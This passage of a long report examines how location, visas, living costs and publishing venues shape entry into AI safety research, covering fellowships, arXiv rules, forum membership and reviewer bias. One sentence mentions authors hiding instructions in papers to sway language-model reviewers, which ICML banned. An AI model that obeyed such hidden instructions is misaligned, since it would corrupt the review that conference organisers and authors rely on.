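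Older data shows a similar pattern. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that 40 per cent of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors, 19 per cent European and 12 per cent Chinese. Its definition of safety was broad and included algorithmic fairness, and some articles did not list nationality.

Anthropic expects staff to spend at least 25 per cent of their time in one of its offices, and more for some roles. Most live in the Bay Area and come in regularly, but some live further away and come in for one week a month. The monthly arrangement makes a job possible for someone whose family is settled in a city with no Anthropic office, if the family can manage without them for a quarter of the year. All interviews are by video, so applicants don't have to travel until they have an offer.

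Fellowships differ in whether they allow remote work. Anthropic's fellows can work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely within the US, UK or Canada. MATS prefers people to come to Berkeley or London and considers remote work only for exceptional candidates. Constellation's Astra fellowship takes place entirely in Berkeley and lasts five months.

### What people gain by being close

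People who work in the same building hear about results before anyone writes them up, and about failures that never get written up. Suppose a researcher is about to spend six weeks on a method, and someone at lunch mentions having tried it last month without success. The researcher could have learned this by email, but would have had to know that there was something to ask about and whom to ask.

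Some of these conversations become joint projects. After a few months, the collaborator can tell an employer what the newcomer is like to work with, and employers in the field trust that kind of reference most. The newcomer may also hear about a job before anyone advertises it.

Changing employers is also easier in the Bay Area. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, written in 2020 by someone who worked at MIRI, records that the writer and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in or near the effective altruism community. The writer thought this was possible only because the area had so many such organisations. People can also take a risk on a new nonprofit if they know that they can get a well-paid programming job without leaving their friends if it fails.

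Habryka moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and a related organisation were there. He thought it very unlikely that the current version of LessWrong would exist if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially. Stories like this show that chance meetings sometimes matter a great deal, but not how often. Researchers on Constellation's website praise its lunchtime discussions and density of talent, but such testimonials leave out people who moved to Berkeley, met nobody useful and went home.

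Moving to Berkeley doesn't get anyone into Constellation, which admits people through its fellowships and residencies and gives longer-term access to selected individuals and teams. A newcomer living nearby may still miss the conversations that happen inside.

An experiment at Harvard Medical School suggests that introductions matter even among researchers at the same institution. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Two people who had been in the same session were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together than two who hadn't, so being in the same city had not been enough. This is encouraging for organisers outside the Bay Area and London, because anyone can arrange a 90-minute session.

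### What research on clusters found

People in large clusters might be more productive because of the cluster, or because productive people move there. The economist Enrico Moretti tried to separate the two explanations in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021). He used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow inventors as they moved between cities. Those who moved to a larger cluster in their field produced more patents afterwards, and their output had not been rising before the move.

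Moretti estimated that the elasticity of an inventor's productivity with respect to cluster size is about 0.07, so doubling the cluster makes each inventor about 5 per cent more productive (2^0.07 ≈ 1.05). Moving from a city with 50 people in the field to one with 1,000 would raise an inventor's productivity by about 23 per cent.

Inventors might still have moved because they had found better jobs, so Moretti also looked at people who stayed where they were while the cluster around them shrank. Digital photography ruined Kodak, the main technology employer in Rochester, New York, and the city's cluster shrank by about half after 1996. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or on photography became about a fifth less productive, compared with inventors in other cities. The general estimate, an elasticity of 0.07, implies a drop of only 5 per cent. Either clusters matter more than that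 estimate suggests, or Rochester's decline also hurt inventors in other ways.

Studies of remote work help to explain how distance can hinder collaboration. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs of people to think up ideas either in the same room or over a video call. The pairs on video came up with fewer ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs, and their distant members did more technical work and less conceptual work. The second study was observational, so its results may reflect the kinds of projects that lead teams to spread across cities.

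If the same is true in AI safety, distance should hurt research leads more than research contributors. A contributor with a well-defined project can probably do most of it from another city. Gleave thinks future research leads need frequent feedback, which is harder to get on a scheduled call.

Moretti's effect may not be the same size in AI safety. His inventors already had jobs, so the estimate doesn't measure whether living in a cluster helps people get one, which could be the larger benefit for a newcomer with no references. On the other hand, AI safety researchers put much of their work online immediately and argue about it on public forums, so they may lose less by living elsewhere than an inventor did in 1985. Even if the full 23 per cent gain applies, it is small enough that a good job in Toronto could easily be better than a mediocre one in Berkeley.

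### Who is allowed to move

Many people who are willing to move can't get permission. Anthropic's fellowship is open to people without credentials, but fellows in the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 needed permission to work full-time in the US, UK or Canada and had to live in that country during the programme. Anthropic didn't sponsor their visas. A self-taught engineer in Nairobi who met every technical requirement would have needed to get a visa some other way before taking part, even remotely.

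Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for permanent staff, though not for every role or candidate. Sponsorship can therefore help foreigners who are already strong enough to get a job there, but not those who need the fellowship to reach that level.

Other fellowships do more. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, exceptional candidates with other commitments can sometimes take part for 20 hours a week, but anyone who needs a J-1 exchange visa to come to the US must do the full 40 unless they take part from the UK or remotely. According to an earlier version from late 2025, people from countries in the US visa waiver programme could get approval within three days, while others needed a business visa that might take far longer. MATS offered places in London to those whose US visas didn't arrive in time. The ERA fellowship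 in Cambridge, England, covers visas, transport and lodging, according to a listing in *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*.

Staying in the US after a fellowship usually requires an employer to sponsor a work visa. The main one for skilled workers is the H-1B. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for people outside the country. CUPA-HR's *Appeals Court Keeps H-1B Fee Blocked During Ongoing Appeals Process* (2026) reports that twenty states sued, a district court struck the payment down, and on 24 July 2026 an appeals court refused to revive it while the government appealed. Despite these rulings, Trump extended the policy for another year on 18 September.

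Lawyers disagreed about the extension's effect. In an update of 21 September 2026, Brown Immigration Law expected no immediate effect because the court order covered the same policy. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) said the immigration service might start collecting the money and argue that the order didn't apply to the new proclamation. Employers hiring from abroad have to plan for both possibilities.

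The $100,000 H-1B visa fee matters much more to a nonprofit than to a frontier lab. It would add about a quarter to the first year's salary bill for a researcher on $380,000, the minimum in one of OpenAI's safety adverts, and double the bill for a nonprofit researcher on $100,000. Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026) reports that, by the administration's count, employers had paid it for just over 700 petitions in the policy's first year.

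The policy also gives an advantage to people with American degrees. Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* (2026) explains that the payment could apply to an engineer in Bengaluru with a new job offer, but did not apply to foreigners already in the US on student visas. Hiring someone with an American master's degree could therefore cost a lab $100,000 less, even if the lab doesn't care about the degree. The share of people registered for the visa who had at least an American master's rose from 45 to 66 per cent in a year. The government had also begun favouring higher-paid applicants in the visa lottery, so the payment may not be the main cause of the rise.

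This advantage might not last. In August 2026 the administration proposed a separate $103,265 fee that would also apply to people already in the US applying for one of the roughly 85,000 capped visas, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). The fee was still a proposal in November (Pabian Law, 2026).

National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 a federal judge struck down a rule that would have admitted foreign students and exchange visitors for at most four years at a time. Many American doctorates take longer than that, so many foreign PhD students would have had to apply for extensions.

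Britain rewards famous universities more openly. Its High Potential Individual visa, introduced in 2022, lets recent graduates of a list of leading foreign universities live and work in the country without a job offer for two years, or three with a doctorate. That visa would meet the Anthropic fellowship's requirement for permission to work. An equally able applicant from an unlisted university would usually need an employer to sponsor them, and the fellowship doesn't sponsor visas. An elite degree can therefore determine who gets a place even when the selectors ignore it.

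### The cost of a year in Berkeley

Living in Berkeley is expensive, though the stipends are larger than many newcomers expect. The figures below are rough assumptions for a single person without children:

| Monthly cost | Room in a shared house | One-bedroom flat |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and utilities | $1,500 | $2,700 |
| Food | $700 | $700 |
| Health insurance | $450 | $450 |
| Transport | $150 | $150 |
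| Everything else | $600 | $600 |
| Total per month | $3,400 | $4,600 |
| Total per year | $40,800 | $55,200 |

Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, and Astra pays $8,400 a month, according to *Astra Fellowship*. MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel for its ten-week autumn 2026 round. All three cover the cost of living in Berkeley during the fellowship.

The trouble starts when it ends. Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to July* cites an estimate from Successif, a careers organisation, that it takes 6 to 16 months to land a job in AI safety. If a quarter of the stipend goes on tax and the fellow saves everything they don't spend, they could stay in Berkeley for this long afterwards:

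| Fellowship | Total stipend | Months in a shared house | Months in a flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 10 weeks | $11,500 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Astra, 5 months | $42,000 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, 4 months | $65,500 | 10.4 | 6.7 |

Only Anthropic's stipend would last through even the shortest job search in that range. Fellows can start looking for work before the programme finishes, or go home and apply from there, but if they go home they lose some of the contacts they came for. Those with savings or parents who can help don't face that choice. Fellows supporting children would run out of money much sooner, and foreigners may have to leave when their visas expire, even if they have money left.

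### Whether the field should spread out

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices in cities such as Seattle, Austin and Atlanta for new organisations, independent researchers and people working remotely. These would mainly benefit mid-career professionals, who often can't move their families however worried they are about AI, and people who want to found an organisation but can't move. A local office would also let people meet researchers before deciding whether to change careers. The paper also argues that separate hubs encourage different views, citing the differing priorities of people in Britain and the Bay Area.

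It also sets out the objections fairly. People capable of running a good hub could do other valuable work instead. AI safety researchers don't gather in a city until it has an office, which nobody wants to open until researchers are there. Offices cost money, although money is not the field's scarcest resource. And a new hub might draw people away from places where they would achieve more.

Moretti's estimate gives a rough idea of how serious the last objection is. Suppose the Bay Area has 1,000 researchers and a new hub attracts 50. With an elasticity of 0.07, each person in the new hub is about 81 per cent as productive as they would be in the Bay Area. For each person who goes there instead of the Bay Area, the field loses the other 19 per cent of their work, plus about 7 per cent of one person's work because everyone in the Bay Area is slightly less productive without them. Each person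 who would otherwise have stayed out of the field adds about 81 per cent of a Bay Area researcher's output.

On these numbers, the hub does harm only if more than about three quarters of its members would otherwise have moved to the Bay Area. The share would be well below that at an office for people with mortgages and children in Seattle, but it might be higher at one that mostly attracted new graduates. The calculation leaves out the cost of the office and the time of whoever runs it. It also assumes that the newcomers can find mentors, who are scarce everywhere, especially outside the existing hubs.

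In 2020 MIRI considered moving from the Bay Area to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimated that at least 400 people from the community around LessWrong lived in the Bay Area. The writer and some housemates went through everyone they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. The writer disliked living in the Bay Area and would have chosen Oxford if everyone could move there at once, but recommended staying because a partial move might destroy the community. Visa rules also meant that people settled in the US couldn't easily follow an employer to Canada.

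The Bay Area keeps its position partly because everyone expects everyone else to stay. One person gains little by moving away on their own, even if most people would prefer another city. The writer doubted that the community needed one dominant hub, and thought local groups elsewhere might have been stronger if their most enthusiastic members hadn't kept moving to Berkeley.

Some effective altruists would rather centre their American community on the East Coast, which has more of the leading universities and is closer to the government in Washington. It is also easier to reach from London, with flights to New York taking about eight hours, compared with eleven to San Francisco. Defenders of the Bay Area reply that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to count as one place, and that people who want to influence AI companies should live near them. The second point is strong for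 anyone working on safety at OpenAI or Anthropic, but weak for someone who advises legislators, and it gives a researcher who studies small, openly available models no reason to pay Californian rent.

Critics also find the Bay Area hierarchical, with a clear line between people who have access to the best offices and people who don't. One critic who preferred Boston admitted that the same would probably happen there if Boston became as important. Other people like the Bay Area because, in their experience, nobody there cares whether a person went to Harvard or dropped out of high school. If they are right, living there could partly make up for the lack of a famous degree, at least for people who can afford to move.

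### Getting in from elsewhere

Short courses are the cheapest way to reach people who live far from a hub. ML4Good, which began as a project of a student group in Paris, runs residential bootcamps of about eight days. ML4Good (2026) announced four more in Europe and planned to add one in East Asia. It looks for people who live in or near the bootcamp's region and have already taken a first step, such as an online course.

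In *Experience report*, an Indian project manager living in Germany describes attending a week-long program in Lyon. The manager was mid-career, had no background in machine learning, and had learned about AI risk mostly from books and podcasts. They went partly to find out whether the arguments held up among people who think about them seriously. A week in another European city is a much smaller commitment than three months in California, so it suits people who aren't yet sure.

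A professional from the business software industry in Bangalore, who completed an online career bootcamp in June 2026, had more mixed feelings. After about three months of contact with effective altruism and AI safety, they found the community livelier than almost any other they had met, and through the bootcamp they learned of opportunities they would have been slow to find alone. But in practice they could do little about much of what went on except talk about it online, and they found it hard to keep up momentum after the course. People seemed to share many openings in private conversations. The newcomer also thought the community's diversity efforts had focused on race and gender and neglected geography, social class and education.

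This is the impression of someone very new to the field, who asked readers to correct it, though several others on the course felt the same. It fits what employers say about relying on people they know. An online course can teach the same material in Bangalore as in Berkeley, but it can't easily provide a colleague who will mention the student when a job comes up. The newcomer's answer is a project that arranges introductions, which is roughly what worked in the Harvard experiment.

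Elsewhere, groups such as the ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town and AISAR in Buenos Aires have tried to develop local researchers. Judging their success, like that of the larger fellowships, would require comparing their participants with the applicants they rejected. For these groups, the comparison would need to count people who find work at home as well as those who leave for London or California.

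Local groups in Europe have produced organisations that matter to the whole field. Pivotal began as a Swiss initiative, and BlueDot grew out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge. A Hungarian group runs an online course that has taken people who were rejected by BlueDot or missed its deadline. Two of the founders of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation, met at a conference in London and began working together at a shared office in Amsterdam. Cheap travel between European cities and the right of EU citizens to work in any member country make such collaboration much easier than it would be for two people in Lagos and Jakarta.

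## Getting published and read: forums, preprints and conferences

Publishing depends much less on where a person lives than mentoring or hiring does. A self-taught engineer in Nairobi can post an argument online as quickly as a researcher in Berkeley. For someone with no references, published work may be their best evidence of ability. AI safety researchers mostly publish on forums, on the preprint server arXiv and at machine learning conferences. None of these requires a degree, but they differ in who approves the work and how much that person knows about the author.

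| Route | Who may post | Who decides | What they can see of the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone, subject to moderation | Moderators, then readers' votes | A username and past posts |
| AI Alignment Forum | Members; others after review | Members and moderators | A username and past posts |
| arXiv | Authors with an endorsement | An endorser, then volunteer moderators | Name and usually employer |
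| Conferences such as ICLR | Anyone | Reviewers and an area chair | Officially nothing |

### Forums

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, though moderators check a newcomer's first posts before they appear. The Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, lets only members post without review, and even professional alignment researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the forum's FAQ, it had 50 to 100 members in 2021. They worked at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, or collaborated with people who did. Membership is hard to get partly because members can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum, so the moderators have to trust their judgement as well as their research.

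Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that someone promotes the post, or submit it to the forum and wait a few days for a decision. If it is accepted, they can join the discussion of it. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum, several times the number of members, so the forum was evidently publishing a good deal of work by non-members.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complains that the moderators refused them membership after a "long and opaque process". The researcher's and Owen Shen's summaries of 70 interpretability papers had just appeared on the forum. A moderator replied that the team treats an application as information to bear in mind, and basically never invites anyone without a long record of alignment work that it thinks is good. The researcher didn't object to a high bar, but wanted the forum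 to publish acceptance rates or examples of a good enough record, so that it wouldn't look like an old boys' club.

A moderator once gave a new member a more candid list of ways to gain membership. People could get their comments promoted, attend an event whose participants the team thought should be members, or be known to the moderator for good alignment work. The last two are much easier for someone who lives near a hub. Still, being refused membership does limited damage, because many of the same researchers also read LessWrong.

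Getting read there is harder than posting. Readers' votes decide how prominently a post appears, and a vote counts for more if the voter's own writing has earned many votes. Established members therefore have more say over what everyone else sees. They also have readers who already know their names, a small version of the Matthew effect.

### Ideas from unknown authors

At least one widely used method came from a pseudonymous blogger, but nobody seems to have measured how much attention forum readers give to people without a well-known employer. The posts and votes are public, although pseudonyms would make the count difficult.

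In August 2020 someone called nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* on LessWrong. A language model such as GPT-2 processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that might come next. nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the numbers from earlier layers:

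scores at layer *n* = *W* × norm(*h*ₙ)

Here *h*ₙ is the list of numbers after layer *n*, norm is the rescaling that the model normally does after its last layer, and *W* is the matrix that turns the result into scores. The scores show roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, a plausible guess often appeared around the middle layers, and later layers refined it. Interpretability researchers took up the method. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published a "tuned lens", which trains a small correction for each layer because the original works badly on some models.

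Readers could try the logit lens on a public model in an afternoon, so it hardly mattered who nostalgebraist was. Conceptual arguments are harder to check, but some have spread too. *Simulators*, a long 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous janus, argued that a language model is better understood as a simulator of characters than as a character with its own goals. A 2023 article in Nature by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors drew on the post. But janus was working at the AI safety company Conjecture at the time, and so had colleagues to test the idea on.

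Like Yudkowsky's career, these cases don't show how often unknown authors succeed. The logit lens also dates from a time when far fewer people were posting about language models.

### Preprints and the endorsement rule

Most machine learning researchers post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before or instead of sending them to a conference. Nobody at arXiv checks whether the results are right, but volunteer moderators reject papers they consider unscholarly or irrelevant to the subject, and new authors need an endorsement before they can submit.

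Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institution was usually enough for a first-time author to post on arXiv. Everyone else had to find an endorser, someone who had posted a certain number of papers in the same area in recent years. Since 21 January, most first-time authors have needed a personal endorsement even if they have an institutional address. arXiv may still endorse people automatically if they have such an address and have already co-authored a paper on the site.

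This removed an advantage that universities gave their staff and students, but it didn't help authors without an affiliation, who already needed an endorser. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, and a MATS fellow can ask a mentor. Someone without such contacts usually has to email an author they have cited, and may now be competing with more people for that author's attention.

Endorsers only have to know the author or look at the paper, and judge that it belongs in the field, without checking its results. Even so, one astronomer turns down every request for lack of time, and one computer scientist asks for a full draft and runs it through an AI review. An author who knows somebody in the field can avoid these refusals and reviews.

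*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that arXiv's endorsement rule is unfair to people outside institutions. The researcher proposed that arXiv provisionally accept papers from authors without endorsers and have its own staff review them. By the researcher's account, arXiv didn't address the argument and replied that it couldn't make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. Having staff review these papers would be fairer, but arXiv is already struggling to review the submissions it gets.

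### How AI-written papers changed the rules

The number of submissions has grown extraordinarily fast. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. The second figure also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Language models have made it much easier to produce papers, including bad ones, and arXiv has tightened its rules several times in response:

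| Date | Change | Likely effect on an unaffiliated newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Limits on review articles and position papers in computer science | Large for people who write arguments rather than report experiments |
| January 2026 | Personal endorsement for most first-time authors | Small, since they already needed one |
| May 2026 | One-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output | Small for careful authors |
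| October 2026 | Two submissions a month, and no more than three active at once | Very small |

The limit on reviews and position papers is probably the arXiv rule that matters most to AI safety. 404 Media describes a position paper as the academic equivalent of an opinion piece, and researchers often use one to set out a new risk or propose a policy. arXiv now requires such papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference first, a rule LessWrong does not have. An unknown author who needs only an endorser to post an experiment on arXiv must therefore persuade reviewers before posting an argument there.

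arXiv suspends authors who leave clear evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote, such as references to papers that don't exist. Authors may use AI if they disclose it. A suspended author can ask to return after a year, but according to CERN Courier (2026), some have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction. An established professor could do this more easily than someone working alone.

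The newest limit may even help newcomers, few of whom write more than two papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors was taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

A separate rule, from February 2026, requires a full English version of every paper. Physics Today reports that papers in other languages made up only about 1 per cent of submissions. The rule adds work for those authors, although a language model can do much of the translation.

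Once a paper is online, readers can see who wrote it and often where they work. Adam Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference, and that a researcher's standing can depend mostly on how many likes they get on Twitter. Someone with 50 followers may need a well-known researcher to share their paper.

### What happens when reviewers can see names

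Conferences try to judge papers without their authors' names. In double-blind review, reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities, whereas in single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin compared reviewers who could see authors' names and employers with reviewers who couldn't at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM). Each paper had two reviewers of each kind. Seeing this information multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company.

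If a reviewer who didn't know where a paper came from would recommend it 30 per cent of the time, the odds of a recommendation are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.58 gives 0.68, or a probability of 40 per cent, and multiplying them by 2.10 gives a probability of 47 per cent. The effect of a top company is particularly relevant to AI safety because much of the field's best-known research comes from frontier labs.

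In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues published another experiment, with a starker result. They sent reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the co-author's. Reviewers apparently held the unfamiliar name against the paper, so anonymity protected the little-known author as well as removing the famous one's advantage.

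### The borderline papers at ICLR

Most large machine learning conferences now use double-blind review, but authors can often reveal themselves by posting a preprint. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) investigated whether prestige still affects decisions at ICLR, a leading conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

Reviewers at ICLR score each paper. When the scores don't settle the matter, a senior researcher called an area chair decides. Of 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues classed 10,416 as borderline, meaning that their average score was within half a standard deviation of the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance that year. ICLR accepted just under half of these.

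They then compared papers that had at least one author at a top 25 computer science institution with papers that had none, using data from 2021 onwards because earlier records lacked affiliations. In 2021, ICLR accepted 55.7 per cent of borderline papers in the first group and 45.2 per cent in the second. In 2025 the figures were 48.3 and 44.9 per cent. Reviewers' scores vary even among borderline papers, which could explain some of the difference. At equal scores, papers without an author at a top 25 institution were 0.5 percentage points less likely to be accepted in one half of the data and 1.6 points less likely in the other.

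Gaps this small could be due to chance. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year, nearly 10,000 times. The shuffles often produced a gap as large as the real one, so the results for 2021 to 2025 are weak evidence on their own. But the researchers had also committed in advance to running the same test on the 2026 conference. Among its 5,486 borderline papers, the gap was 2.8 points, and only about 3 per cent of shuffles produced one as large.

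The gap also depends on how prestige is measured. Institutions ranked 11th to 25th had a larger advantage than the top ten, which is unexpected if area chairs are swayed by famous names, and the gap didn't hold up under a different measure of standing. The ranking covers only universities, so a paper written entirely by Google DeepMind staff presumably counted as having no top author, which could hide part of the effect of prestige.

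The strongest clue comes from preprints. Papers without a top 25 author were 3.4 points less likely to be accepted if a preprint had made their authors identifiable before the decision, but only 0.2 points less likely if there was no preprint. Country showed a similar pattern. Papers from outside rich Western democracies were 2.6 points less likely to be accepted with a preprint and 1.8 points more likely without one.

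Area chairs may have come across a preprint online without breaking any rules, since ICLR allows preprints. They may also never have seen the preprints. Authors choose whether to post one, and those who do may differ from those who don't in confidence, seniority or field, in ways that affect the two groups differently.

For an unknown, unaffiliated author, the several extra months of readers a preprint brings probably outweigh the possible harm in review. About 38 per cent of the papers with usable scores and decisions were borderline, so a 3.4-point gap among them comes to about 1.3 points overall, assuming there is no gap among the rest. The gap may also exist because preprints help well-known authors, not because they hurt unknown ones.

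### Whether outsiders faced a higher bar

A gap at equal scores doesn't prove that area chairs were unfair, because they read the paper, the reviews and the authors' replies, and may notice strengths that aren't reflected in the scores. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also used an outcome test, which compares how the papers did later. If area chairs demand more of one group, the papers they accept from it should be better on average, and so should the ones they reject.

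Suppose two groups each submit 100 papers, with 25 papers at each quality level from 4 to 7. Area chairs accept papers from famous institutions if they are at least a 5, but papers from elsewhere only if they are at least a 6:

| Authors | Accepted | Average quality if accepted | Average quality if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous institution | 75 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Elsewhere | 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

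The papers from elsewhere are better in both columns, although the two groups started out identical. Most outcome tests can examine only one column. Police records, for example, don't show what was in the cars that officers didn't search. But ICLR publishes its rejections, so Ibrahim and colleagues could trace about 70 per cent of the rejected borderline papers to later versions.

They measured a paper's citations, two kinds of novelty, and disruption, meaning how often later researchers cited it instead of the work it built on. For rejected papers, they also measured the standing of wherever the paper finally appeared. They compared these outcomes by institution, by country and by whether any author's name suggested a woman, which made 27 comparisons, with four outcomes for accepted papers and five for rejected ones. They would conclude that a group faced a higher bar only if ICLR had accepted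 fewer of its papers at equal scores and its papers had later done better.

None of the 27 met this standard. Papers from outside the top 25 institutions received fewer citations than the others, whether ICLR accepted or rejected them. Accepted papers from non-Western countries received more citations than their scores predicted, but ICLR had not been accepting fewer papers from those countries. The comparisons by gender were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

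Area chairs could still have been using prestige as a shortcut. For example, an area chair might accept any paper with a more than 50 per cent chance of being good. If two papers look equally promising, but 52 per cent of such papers from top institutions are good and only 48 per cent of those from elsewhere are, an area chair who sees the names would accept the paper from the top institution and reject the other. An outcome test would not detect a problem, because both groups faced the same 50 per cent threshold. But the second paper was rejected because of where its authors worked, which blind review is meant to prevent. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it would also explain why the gap almost disappears when there is no preprint.

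The null result doesn't prove that area chairs did this, either. They may have responded to something else about papers with preprints. Or they may have held outsiders to a higher standard, and the measures may have missed it because famous institutions attract citations whether or not their papers are better. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citation counts, but this may not remove the whole advantage. A conference could test this better by banning preprints before decisions in some randomly chosen subject areas and checking whether the gap shrank there.

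### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers increasingly use language models. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, cite an estimate that these models may have substantially altered up to 17 per cent of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. To test whether author details bias such models, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the journal PNAS and had it act as both an editor and a reviewer. They attached 40 invented authors in turn to each paper, and placed each author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The papers' content stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the 402,500 responses must have come from the author line.

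The little-known universities lowered the editor's quality score for a paper by about 1 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.6 per cent. They also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The effect on rejections was 1.6 percentage points larger for women than for men, and this gap remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

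Showing the model any author's name cut rejections by 1.7 points, which outweighed the increase from a little-known university. Huber's human reviewers, by contrast, were harsher on a paper with an unknown author's name than on one with no name.

These effects are small, but all ten papers were good enough for PNAS, so few were close to rejection. Prestige could matter more for borderline work, as it seems to at ICLR. GPT-4o-mini is also long out of date, and newer models may behave differently. Howell and colleagues mention a separate audit of nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions in reviews of machine learning papers.

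Preprints can undermine blind review by language models as well as by people. A model receives only the text it is given, so a conference can in principle hide names from it more reliably than from a person. But GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers before Howell and colleagues disguised the titles and abstracts, because its training data had included earlier versions of the papers or news stories about them.

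### Whether to bother with peer review

Many AI safety researchers don't submit their work to conferences, and David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, thinks this is a mistake. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer describes, he listed the reasons they give: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy with other things.

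The first reason holds only if nobody outside the group has anything useful to add. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing the field's methods because they don't engage with the usual academic venues. A reviewer from that field might have pointed out the duplication. The second reason is a gap in training, which fits Gleave's argument that a PhD teaches people to write for sceptical outsiders. A more experienced co-author could also fill that gap.

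Lack of time is a better reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". But authors can post a preprint immediately and then submit the same paper to a conference, so readers needn't wait for the reviewers. Authors lose time mainly by writing the paper and answering reviews. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect artificial general intelligence to take off within two years may feel they have no time to write.

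Voting on the Alignment Forum requires less scrutiny than conference review, although its founders thought a well-designed forum could do much of what journals do and described readers' ratings as a kind of peer review. Voters choose what they read, can see who wrote it, and can vote for a post because they like its conclusion. Nobody has to check the experiment, and a post can get hundreds of votes from people who all share the same mistaken assumption. A conference reviewer is supposed to read a paper closely, give reasons for a verdict and disregard who might have written it, and may come from another part of the field.

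Peer review often falls short of this too. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews, and the conference ICML has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable review from a language model. By contrast, a good discussion on LessWrong starts within hours, and anyone can read the objections and the author's answers. Votes are a poor substitute for peer review, but careful comments from people who disagree with the author can be as useful as a review, though a post may not attract any.

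A well-known researcher at a safety organisation loses little by skipping conferences, since the people who matter to them will read the work anyway. A newcomer loses more, because employers and academics who have never read LessWrong value acceptance at ICLR. Krueger warned that some established academics who do read LessWrong come away thinking its users are confident and ignorant.

*An Alignment Journal* announces a journal intended to fill some of the gaps between existing venues, on the grounds that peer review of alignment research is fragmented and reviewers get little reward. The journal could give unknown authors careful readers before they have a following. But if its reviewers all came from the organisations that supplied the Alignment Forum's first members, it would do little to bring in the outsiders whose criticism Krueger thinks the field is missing.

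## Who counts as an expert in government and public debate

Few legislators read conference papers or the Alignment Forum. Most learn about AI risk from advisers, witnesses and the news, and usually can't check what they hear. The people who choose these experts therefore have a good deal of influence over what governments believe. Governments nominate people to international panels, committee staff invite witnesses to hearings, and reporters choose whom to call. These groups don't all want the same thing from an expert.

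### The International AI Safety Report

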